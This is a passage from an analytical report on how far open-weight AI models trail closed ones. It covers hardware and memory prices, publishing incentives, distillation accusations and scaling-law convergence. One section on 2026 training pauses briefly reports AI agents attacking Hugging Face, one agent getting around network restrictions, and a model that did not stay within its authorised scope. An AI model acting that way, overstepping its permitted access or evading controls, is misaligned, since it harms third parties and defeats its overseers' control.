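When Epoch AI published its study, an RTX 5090 cost under $2,500. In October 2026 it cost $9,400 in the United States, according to TechSpot figures cited in TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) explains that its survey records the lowest price at which a card is in stock. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), using a different price tracker, puts the card at about $6,900, which is $4,920 above its launch price of $1,999. The two prices may come from different weeks. The card now costs around three or four times what it did, not including the rest of the computer.

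Open models that need a $9,400 graphics card are not accessible to billions of people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) described open models that run on a personal computer that way, which was optimistic even for a $2,500 card. An RTX 5080 cost $2,200 in the same October survey, but its 16 GB of memory is enough for only about 12 billion parameters on Epoch AI's assumptions.

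A high-memory desktop now compares quite well with a gaming card. Tom's Hardware reports that a DGX Spark starts at $4,999 with 64 GB of memory and costs roughly $7,000 to $9,000 with 128 GB. The 128 GB version could hold Mistral Small 4, a mixture-of-experts model whose 119 billion parameters need about 64 GB at 4 bits. Apple's Mac Studio goes up to 512 GB, and TechRadar reports that this version costs at least $22,299.

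Even a 512 GB machine doesn't have enough memory for Muse Spark Open, which needs working memory on top of its 493 GB of weights. Meta's instructions call for two 512 GB machines, which cost at least $44,598, or four 256 GB machines, which cost slightly less. Two 512 GB machines also have enough memory for Mistral Large 4.

The third option is a data-centre server. Mistral AI provides a 4-bit version of the earlier Mistral Large 3 that runs on one server with eight Nvidia A100 or H100 processors. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, which is plenty for that model's 675 billion parameters but very tight for Mistral Large 4. Newer processors have more memory, with 141 GB in each H200 and 192 GB in each B200, according to Thunder Compute, which rents them out. These servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars even before memory prices rose.

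| Set-up | Memory | Price in late 2026 | A model it can hold at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | About $6,900 to $9,400, card only | Qwen 3.8 27B, limited context |
| DGX Spark, smaller version | 64 GB | From $4,999 | Qwen 3.8 27B, longer context |
| DGX Spark, larger version | 128 GB | About $7,000 to $9,000 | Mistral Small 4 (119 billion) |
| Two Mac Studios | 1,024 GB | From $44,598 | Muse Spark Open (816 billion) |
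| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) |

These prices are mainly due to a shortage of memory chips. AI data centres need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make on the same silicon wafers as the ordinary memory in computers and graphics cards. High-bandwidth memory sells for more, so they have moved production towards it. Engadget cites projections that data centres will use about 70% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026. It also cites a JP Morgan forecast that by the end of the year DRAM will cost five times what it did in 2024.

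Graphics card prices rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot. In Germany, the price of an RTX 5090 rose 132% in the year to October 2026, and prices for Nvidia's current gaming cards as a whole rose 66%, according to data from the website 3DCenter in the Russian-language article *За год видеокарты Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 подорожали в Европе* (2026). Prices may not fall for a long time, since Micron, one of the three companies that make about 90% of DRAM, expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

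The cost of running a given level of AI at home depends on two opposing trends. Developers keep fitting the same ability into less memory, but each gigabyte keeps getting more expensive. In March 2025, Apple charged about $9.62 per extra gigabyte for the step from 96 GB to 512 GB. About 20 months later it charges $37.26, which is 3.9 times as much. Meanwhile, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, which came out less than eight months earlier, and needs less than half as much memory. One pair of models is very weak evidence, but if that pace were typical, a fixed level of performance would still be getting cheaper to run locally. Keeping up with the best open-weight models doesn't benefit from this trend, because those models aren't shrinking.

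### Why a data centre is usually cheaper

A data centre saves mostly by grouping requests, so that it serves many users each time it reads the model's parameters. If twenty people could share a DGX Spark running Qwen 3.8 27B this way, its ceiling would rise from 19 to about 370 tokens per second in total.

In practice a small machine can't get that far. Each conversation needs its own cache, which Epoch AI puts at 6.6 GiB, so twenty of them would take 132 GiB, more than even the larger DGX Spark has. The chip's computing speed also becomes a bottleneck at some point. With a mixture-of-experts model, the twenty users' tokens need different experts, so the machine has to read more of the model, and the saving is large only when there are many more users. A data centre has enough memory, computing power and users, and it can keep its machines busy around the clock, while an office open 40 hours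 a week leaves its machine idle three-quarters of the time.

Mistral AI charges 70 cents per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 4. Two Mac Studios running the same model for one user can generate at most about 43 tokens per second, or 1.35 billion tokens in a year of nonstop use. Mistral would charge about $2,800 for that much output, so it would take nearly 16 years to recover the $44,598 price of the two machines, before counting electricity.

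(This leaves out the hosted customer's input charges. With ten tokens of input for every token of output, the hosted bill would be about four times as high, and the machines would pay for themselves in under four years if reading the input took them no time. In reality it would slow them down, and Mistral charges a tenth of the usual price for input it has recently processed.)

A gaming card compares just as poorly with paying for a hosted model. The $9,400 price of an RTX 5090 would buy about 4.5 billion output tokens from Mistral Large 4, a far bigger model than the card can hold. At a million tokens a day, that would last 12 years. Hosted prices for a given level of performance have been falling, so a buyer who pays as they go would probably do even better.

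Local hardware can be cheaper than a data centre for an organisation that already owns it or has a large, steady backlog of work. An archive with millions of scanned pages to summarise can process many pages at once and run all night, which gives it much of the data centre's cost advantage even though it has no other users.

### What local running still offers

Privacy is the most common reason to pay more to run a model locally. A doctor or lawyer who sends a client's file to a hosted model has to trust the host's promises about storing and reading it, and may not have the right to send it at all. With a local model, the file stays on the office's own machine. The auction house Christie's runs models on Mac Studios, according to Apple's finance chief, cited by TechRadar. Running a model locally also makes the owner responsible for securing the machine, which a small office may do less well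 than a large host.

A local model also works without an internet connection, for example on a ship or in a clinic with unreliable service, and no supplier can cut off access or raise the price.

Nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded. Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and deprecated its hosted version less than eleven months later, on 31 October 2026, directing new projects to Large 4 (Mistral AI, *Mistral Large 3*, 2025). If the hosted version disappeared, a customer who had tested it carefully would have to repeat that work on the new model, but one who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

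Storing a model's weights costs much less than running the model, because the weights need fast memory only while the model is running and can otherwise stay on an ordinary hard drive. A small organisation can therefore use a hosted service for its daily work, keep a copy of the weights, and rent a server to run them if every host drops the model.

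## What keeps open-weight developers close to the leaders, and what could leave them behind?

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it for good, but they will get a better one only if a company trains and publishes it. Few companies do this near the frontier, and most of them are Chinese. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months of 2026, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and download counts don't measure the number of users, because one company's servers can fetch the same model many times. Hugging Face also compared the largest strong open models of each month. The Chinese ones had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion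 parameters, while the American ones stayed below 130 billion in five of the seven months.

If the Chinese developers stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a month every month until another developer published a better model. Meta and Mistral AI, which also publish large open-weight models, would be the obvious candidates.

### Why companies publish, and why they stop

Publishing weights costs a developer revenue, because other companies can then host the model and charge less for it. Chinese developers have accepted this loss in exchange for trust, brand recognition and users around the world, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The loss is smaller for a company that is behind, because few customers will pay a premium for a closed model that is six months out of date. If the company publishes the weights, the same model may be the best open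 one available. A company that catches up with the leaders has more revenue to lose by publishing.

Developers can publish open weights and still charge large companies that sell access to them, and that income gives developers a reason to keep publishing. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells the model as a service and makes more than $20 million a year to negotiate a commercial agreement. The Indian Express' *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model* cites an unnamed source who put Moonshot's share of the revenue at up to 30%. A host that gives up 30% has to charge about 43% more to keep the same income, so small customers may end up paying part of the fee, though they can still run the weights themselves.

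Companies often change their minds about whether to release their models' weights. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta then moved towards closed models, and later said it would eventually offer open versions of them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes this reversal and an opposite one by Baidu, which gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out.

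Alibaba is the most important recent case. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, and *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reported that it would publish the weights the following week. In November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but Epoch AI had noted in April that Alibaba had been keeping its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. On that account, the plan to publish Qwen3.8-Max's weights was the exception.

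The change makes little difference to people who buy by the token. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, a quarter less than it charged overseas users for Qwen3.8-Max. But nobody else can host Qwen4-Max, so if Alibaba raises the price, no rival can offer the model for less. A hospital that needs to keep its files on site can't use the model.

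Alibaba's reasons are unclear, but a draft rule that China's Ministry of Commerce announced a month earlier may have influenced it. The rule would require a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that it would apply to models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. According to ChinaTalk, a model could also qualify by using at least $10^{26}$ computing operations in training. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached that level by 20 October, and the largest were at about a fifth of it. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max do exceed the parameter threshold.

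The ministry says it doesn't want to stop open releases, and it has promised streamlined procedures for them, such as automatic licences. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* describes the result as "immediate approval upon filing". The rule wouldn't cover weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before it takes effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the interim registration for open release by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). As of 20 November, the registration requirement was in force but its scope was still unsettled, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

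If approval really is automatic, the rule will change little at first. But the draft requires no licence for selling access over the internet, so the rule would still favour closed models slightly. The government could also block an open release by refusing the licence.

Worries about misuse may matter more as models improve. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot both reduced their newest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing them. This lets a developer keep publishing its models, but deliberately leaves them further behind in that one area.

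### Copying, hiring and knowing that something works

Even if the companies keep publishing, they still have to keep up with rivals that have far more computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI points out that a clever method helps a poorer lab catch up only if it helps that lab more than the richer one.

Original research probably doesn't explain why open-weight developers stay close to the leaders. DeepSeek has invented useful techniques, and a shortage of chips gives its researchers a strong reason to look for savings. But testing an idea at scale also takes a lot of computing, and the biggest improvements tend to save more for developers who train bigger models. Google developed the transformer and OpenAI developed the first reasoning model, and both companies have plenty of computing. Leading companies can also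 pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying is more promising, and a follower can start without knowing much. Within seven months, a team of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, from only a rough description of its design. Their version scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and used around half the computing. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1. In both cases, followers knew where to spend their effort just from knowing that the result was possible.

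SemiAnalysis describes the race as a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes again. In its data, the time open models take to match the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation. But a generation's first model is an easy target, since the leader may have released several better ones by the time an open model matches it. The ECI series, which compares open models with the whole record of closed ones, shows no such halving.

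Copying has limits because knowledge also flows to the leaders. OpenAI loses researchers to Mistral AI but hires others from universities and smaller laboratories. The leaders can also read DeepSeek's papers, and they may be faster at using what they learn. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic, which has ample computing power, reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method in about two weeks. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept working.

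Followers should at least be able to run fewer failed experiments, and so use a larger share of their research computing on the final training run. Epoch AI made a rough check of this using the accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. It found that MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai doesn't. Both companies still spend more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't removed the need for experiments.

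### How much does distillation help?

Distillation, by contrast, clearly favours the follower. A laboratory can improve a weaker model a lot by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, but the owner of the strongest model has no better model to use. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms of use.

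Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. The company counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, and said most of them targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, according to a Euronext news report.

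Anthropic has an interest in these accusations of unauthorised distillation, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter controls on selling them chips. Outsiders can't check its records. The White House has made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and Chinese officials called that accusation unfounded. US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at this scale (Osmonbekov, 2026), so Anthropic has asked the government for help.

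Even if every count is right, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much they helped. Epoch AI assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil its own R1 model into smaller ones, so MiniMax would have had far more than it needed for a similar exercise and DeepSeek less than half. Yet DeepSeek and Moonshot have repeatedly had the best open-weight model on the ECI, and none of the record-setters listed earlier came from MiniMax. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 held the record in June, wasn't among the three companies Anthropic named in February. This suggests that distilling Claude is far from the whole explanation for how open-weight developers keep up, though Z.ai could have learned from other models.

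DeepSeek's experiment with R1 gives better evidence of what distillation can do. The smaller models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

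The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but very little of its ability in science. The science questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%. The estimated reduction in training compute therefore depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the compute needed for a given science score several-fold, and for a given mathematics score by a factor of a hundred or more.

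The evidence for distillation is weaker across a wide range of tasks. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size using a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one of several things its developers did differently. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for a several-fold difference in computing, but not a tenfold one.

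Nobody has properly measured how many months this saves. Some figures from earlier in the report allow a rough estimate. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's computing, training budgets grow about 4.1-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go 6 times as far each year. The leader's effective compute, which is computing adjusted for better algorithms, then grows about 25-fold a year, and the follower reaches the leader's position after

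$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 25} \approx 0.72 \text{ years}$$

or nearly nine months. If distillation is worth a factor of 4, the remaining difference is 2.5-fold and the delay is about three and a half months, so distillation saves about five months. If it's worth a factor of 2, it saves two and a half.

These results are in the same range as the measured lags, but that's weak support because the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 1x to 50x a year, which would make a factor of 4 equal to anywhere between three months and a year of progress. A good measurement would need two models trained with the same compute and methods, one with a rival's outputs and one without, and tests that neither developer had prepared for. The companies that could run this experiment have little reason to publish the result.

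Distillation alone is also usually not enough to teach a model to act over many steps, because the model needs a lot of trial and error of its own. The follower still has to build practice tasks and pay for the reinforcement learning.

### Secret methods, chips and money

If followers can't copy a method, the leader's secrets could keep it ahead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to find out how much such secrets are worth. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to their scores $y$ on the MMLU-Pro test:

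$$\ln\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $c$ is training compute, $\delta$ is progress that all developers share, $\nu$ is the developer's own advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is any effect specific to the model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ten times as much compute raises it by 0.79, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

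Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model early in the period with the best at the end. They also compared the first model to pass a low threshold (a score of 15% after correcting for guessing) with the smallest model that passed it later.

| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model (Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5) | Smallest model above 15% (Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
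| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the top, nearly all the improvement came from a roughly 5,000-fold increase in computing. The developer's own methods added 0.3, equivalent to multiplying computing by $10^{0.3/0.79}$, or about 2.4. At the low threshold they added 0.8, equivalent to multiplying it by about 10, and together with shared progress they let the later model match the earlier one with a fiftieth of the computing. Secret methods therefore matter most to people who train small models, and the small developers in the data were less efficient than all ten major ones. This is a much bigger disadvantage for a university that wants to train its own model than for one that downloads Nvidia's.

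The study is less informative about how long a secret can keep a leader ahead. It leaves out reasoning models, the most valuable secret of the period, because it lacked data on the computing they use to answer. When Mertens and colleagues included ten such models, computing explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than anything else. A "developer's own methods" can also include learning from a stronger model, so part of what looks like secret knowledge may be distillation. The computing figures for some large closed models are outside estimates, but the main pattern held when the researchers removed those estimates.

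If computing power is the main source of the lead, how the lead changes will depend largely on chips and money. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in total computing power between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much, and that this is why the gap in capability hasn't either. It expects little narrowing over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese developers back. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI names as Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap may be widening. Chinese developers can still rent chips abroad, and smuggling or better domestic chips could give them more computing power later. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether unequal spending produces a lasting lead also depends on how one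 measures performance.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can protect its lead by not selling its best model. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Rivals can't easily distil it, so they have to distil a weaker model instead. But withholding a model also reduces sales revenue, which the leaders need to pay for computing. A company that wants to stay far ahead therefore has to choose between earning income now and keeping its model's outputs from rivals, unless using the model for its own research is worth more than selling it.

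If AI does much of the work of AI research, that could change the race more than any of the other possibilities, because the company with the best model would improve faster and use each better model to build the next. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A developer whose models were six months behind would have had roughly the same help in August that Anthropic had in February, which was almost none by this measure. Chinese laboratories can't make up the difference by buying access to Claude, because Anthropic doesn't sell it in China.

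But a company can have AI lead a quarter of its tasks and still speed up very little if those tasks weren't holding it up. Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings, found no sustained doubling in its pace of development. We would expect that if other things, such as waiting for training runs or choosing what to try, still take most of the time. The index is a good reason to watch for a widening lag, but poor evidence that AI-assisted research has already caused one.

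### Pauses at the front

The leaders also slowed their own work in 2026, which gives followers time. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around its network restrictions, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them with software tools. Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

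A two-week pause can shorten the lag by two weeks at most, and only if the company that pauses is in the lead. When OpenAI paused, Anthropic kept releasing models, and by late November its Claude Fable 5.2 led the best open-weight model by a wide margin on the Artificial Analysis index. Developers that rely on distillation also gain less from a pause than others, since they have no new model to learn from in the meantime.

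Shelving a release differs from pausing training. When a developer shelves a release, the public frontier stays where it was, so open-weight models appear to catch up, but the developer still has the better model. If the developer keeps using that model for research, its real lead may even grow. OpenAI's September pause was stricter because it also stopped the most capable models from using tools, which they need for most research work. A pause of that kind at all the leading companies, lasting several months, could bring open-weight models close to the frontier, but nothing on that scale happened in 2026.

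## Do capabilities converge if the leaders keep spending more?

Unless they pause for a long time, the leading developers will probably keep raising their budgets faster than anyone else. Their models won't necessarily get further ahead, because each extra dollar may buy less than the one before. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns fall so steeply that a developer with a tiny fixed budget eventually trains a model nearly as good as the leader's. A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, including all three authors of that paper, showed that this is true on only some measures of performance.

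### Tasks with a ceiling

Convergence is easiest to see when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company that spent a hundred times more on one today would gain almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings, where more computing can't improve the score, from practical ones, where the score can still rise but nobody benefits. A voice control that only needs to recognise a fixed list of commands has a practical ceiling, since understanding rarer words wouldn't make it more useful. With either kind of ceiling, the leader stops benefiting from more spending once it reaches the ceiling, while falling costs bring everyone else closer to it.

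Technical ceilings may be rare. Pilz and colleagues cite Hestness and others (2017), who found a ceiling only in a simplified experiment and thought that most applications were still far from their ceilings. A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for example by building its model into products they already use.

### A thousand dollars against a growing budget

Language models have something like a ceiling too. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts each next token of a text. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Nobody can predict human writing perfectly, so the loss has a floor. For a model trained with $C$ computing operations, split sensibly between parameters and text, Gundlach and colleagues use

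$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

The loss has a floor of 1.7. The first term is the reducible loss, which more computing can remove. It is 0.85 at $10^{20}$ operations. Ten times as much computing lowers it by 0.25, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.18.

They then imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about $10^{20}$ operations. Every year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation go 2.8 times as far. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, a rate based on the growth of the largest models between 2010 and 2022, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After $t$ years the difference in loss is

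$$\Delta L = 0.85\left(3.92^{-0.155t} - 14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

| Years | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The difference peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to about 0.09 after ten. By then the leader spends about $340 million on a model, while the small developer still spends $1,000. A difference of 0.09 means the leader's model gives the correct next token a probability about 9% higher on average.

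The gap closes because the leader's reducible loss can't fall below zero. The gap can therefore never be wider than the small developer's own reducible loss. After ten years that is 0.10, so even unlimited spending by the leader would widen the gap only from 0.09 to 0.10. This is why Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's rate of spending makes little difference in the long run. If the leader stopped raising its spending after five years, the gap at ten years would be about 0.06.

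Setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives the time of the peak, where $g_h$, $g_a$ and $g_i$ are the yearly factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's extra spending, and $\alpha$ is 0.155:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_h g_a g_i)}{\ln(g_h g_a)}\right)$$

The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula. At the peak the leader is spending about 70 times as much as the small developer, whatever they both started with. A university with a hundredth of the leader's budget would therefore already be past the peak, if it has kept its own budget constant. (The result is more sensitive to $\alpha$. An older estimate of 0.057 puts the peak at about nine years. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, gives "roughly five years" for the main example, but the formula gives 3.3.)

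Lynch told Murray that businesses should think of scale as "a short-term strategy", which goes further than the loss figures justify. Gundlach and colleagues date the start of the $1,000 race to 2017, so year ten is 2027, and a model trained for $1,000 today should already have a loss within about 0.1 of the best. But at the same yearly rates, the cost of training GPT-3 falls from $4.6 million in 2020 to about $1,300 in 2026. The calculation therefore seems to put something like GPT-3 within about 0.1 of today's frontier, and few people who have used both would call them nearly equal. Some of the difference in ability comes from newer kinds of training that the loss law leaves out. The rest suggests that a small difference in loss can mean a large difference in ability.

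### Running a model on a fixed budget

Most small actors run models instead of training them, and Gundlach and colleagues expect those users to catch up much sooner. Their example is a user who always pays one cent per million tokens. They assume that prices fall 9x a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 study. At that rate, the user can run a model that is in effect nine times larger each year. Training a model nine times larger takes about 81 times as much computing, because it also needs nine times as much text. Better training methods add another factor of 2.8, so the effective compute behind the user's model grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's.

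At those rates, a user whose model has a thousandth of the leader's effective compute catches up in about two and a half years. After that, the user can afford to run the leader's own model, so there is no gap as long as the leader sells that model.

How robust is this? If prices fall by a factor $r$ each year, the user gains on the leader only when

$$r^2 \times 2.8 > 14$$

which means that $r$ has to be above 2.2. Arguably the 2.8 shouldn't be there, because the price of a fixed benchmark score already reflects better training. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge some overlap but consider it negligible. Without that factor, $r$ has to be above 3.7. The rates for best-value models in *The Price of Progress*, 5.3x for science and 11.7x for mathematics, pass either test. Zhu's market average of 1.7x passes neither. The calculation also assumes that an answer always takes the same number of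 tokens, and reasoning models have broken that assumption.

### What the data showed

Gundlach and colleagues looked for convergence in 2025 data from Artificial Analysis. They compared the best score of any model on MMLU-Pro with the best score among models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens. The gap narrowed quickly, as they had predicted for users with fixed budgets.

The evidence on training was less clear, and they call it inconclusive. They had no figures for training budgets, so they compared models with the same number of parameters and found that the gap seemed constant or growing. Models with 7 billion parameters were last among the best in about 2023, so the formula puts the peak around 2027, which is consistent with the gap still being wide in 2025. But the gap on MMLU-Pro was widest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the formula predicts. The number of parameters is also a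 poor guide to a training budget now that developers train small models on far more text or distil them from larger ones.

They also tried to convert loss into a more meaningful measure, scores on the original MMLU test. These scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the gap between the leader and the small developer starts small, grows large and then shrinks again. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row.

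Another of their methods asks how much human text an ideal observer would need in order to work out which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The answer is about $2.65/\Delta L$ tokens. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the number rises as the models become more alike, which is correct, but it rises slowly. In the example above it is 13 tokens at the peak and 30 after ten years, which is only a sentence or two. (A person would need far more text than an ideal observer.)

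The narrowing gap on MMLU-Pro is also weak evidence of convergence, because scores can't exceed 100% and a leader already close to the top has little room to stay ahead. The lag figures for open-weight models can't settle the question either, because the companies that train those models don't have fixed budgets.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson and colleagues set out to find which measures converge. They treat performance as a function $P(C)$ of effective compute, and they require only that it is smooth and never falls as compute rises. The small developer's compute grows as $a^t C_0$ and the leader's as $b^t C_0$, with $b > a > 1$. In the example, $a$ is 3.92 and $b$ is 14. They call a measure "meek" if, for every such $a$, $b$ and starting point $C_0$,

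$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

and "mighty" if not.

Their first result is that the two developers' scores converge on every bounded measure. Both developers' effective compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same maximum and the difference between them shrinks to zero. This applies to every test with a maximum score, and also to loss, which has a minimum.

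Unbounded measures can converge too, but only if they grow extremely slowly. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded measure converges if and only if

$$\lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\log\log C} = 0$$

In words, it has to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof needs a mild condition, that the slope of $P$ against $\log\log C$ eventually only rises or only falls.)

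If performance is exactly $\log C$, the leader's score is $t\log b + \log C_0$ and the small developer's is $t\log a + \log C_0$, so the gap grows by the same amount every year. Over time, the ratio of the two scores approaches $\log b/\log a$, which is 1.93 in the example. If performance is instead $\log\log C$, the gap is the logarithm of that ratio, so it approaches $\ln 1.93 \approx 0.66$. A measure that grows like $\log\log C$ is therefore the borderline case, in which the gap levels off but doesn't close.

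Hardly any measure in practical use falls below that line without having a ceiling. To add 0.69 to $\log\log C$, a developer has to square its compute, for example from $10^{20}$ operations to $10^{40}$. In practice, then, we only need to ask whether a measure has a ceiling. The ECI has no ceiling, and Ho and colleagues found that capability on that kind of scale rises roughly in line with $\log C$. So a leader whose spending keeps growing exponentially extends its lead over a developer with a fixed budget by a similar number of points every year.

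Fogelson and colleagues also show that the same measures converge if compute grows as a power of time, such as its square or cube, instead of exponentially. A moderate slowdown in spending therefore delays convergence but doesn't change which measures converge.

### One pair of models, two answers

The table of losses shows convergence by one measure and divergence by another. The difference in reducible loss shrinks after its peak, but the ratio grows from 1 to about 7 in ten years and to 52 in twenty. Which measure matters depends on what people want from the model.

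Errors are a good example. Suppose that a question takes $T$ tokens to answer and every one has to be right. If the reducible loss per token is $\ell$, the model gets each token right with probability $e^{-\ell}$ and the whole answer right with probability $e^{-\ell T}$. When errors are rare, the error rate is therefore

$$\varepsilon \approx \ell T$$

Halving the error rate means halving the reducible loss, which takes $2^{1/0.155}$, or about 90, times as much computing. The small developer catches up on accuracy because accuracy can't go above 100%. But engineers often count reliability in nines (99% is two nines and 99.9% is three), and the number of nines rises with $\log C$ without limit, so the leader keeps getting further ahead on that measure.

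The leader pulls ahead very slowly, though. With the numbers above, it needs almost 12 years to get one nine ahead, and by then it is spending 2.8 million times as much as the small developer. Fogelson and colleagues' classification shows only that a gap won't close, not whether the gap is worth the money.

Task length behaves in a similar way. If a task has $n$ steps, each with an error rate $\varepsilon$, and any error is fatal, then the longest task the model completes half the time has

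$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

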